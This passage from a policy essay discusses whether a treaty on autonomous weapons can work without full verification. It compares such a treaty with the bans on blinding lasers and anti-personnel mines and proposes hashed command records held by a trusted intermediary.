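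The bans that states respect most easily may not be a good guide to autonomous weapons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists conditions that help arms control succeed: a clear line between what is allowed and forbidden, a weapon that seems more horrible than useful, a way to know whether others comply, and a small number of states that need to agree. Blinding lasers meet the first two conditions well, but autonomous weapons meet them poorly because people disagree about where to draw the line and armies expect the weapons to be very useful.

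Anti-personnel mines are a better comparison, because armies value them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states openly announced that they were leaving the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. Better inspections would not have kept them in. Verification can reassure a state that its rivals are complying with a treaty, but it can't help much when the most threatening rival, in this case Russia, never joined.

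The case for a treaty without full verification is therefore strongest where secret cheating would bring little advantage. Secretly building a few weapons to hunt individual soldiers would probably not change the balance of power, but hiding a swarm able to destroy an opponent's missile launchers might. Gubrud and Altmann similarly think records, inspections and investigations would be enough for a ban on fully autonomous weapons that attack people or less important military targets, but that weapons of strategic importance may need stronger measures. They also expect a powerful autonomous weapon to need extensive testing, which is harder to hide than a software update.

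A treaty can also change what states do even if no violator is caught. The ICRC (2026) argues that binding rules would give developers clarity, spare them costly redesigns and encourage shared standards. If engineers have to design a weapon from the start to record each command, the country's own courts may be able to examine it more easily, even if no foreign inspector ever sees it.

States could begin with such records while the Geneva talks continue. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes under a voluntary arrangement and confirm that a recording was authentic if a state chose to release it. A state accused of letting a machine choose whom to attack could then use the recording to answer the charge, although it could still withhold it.
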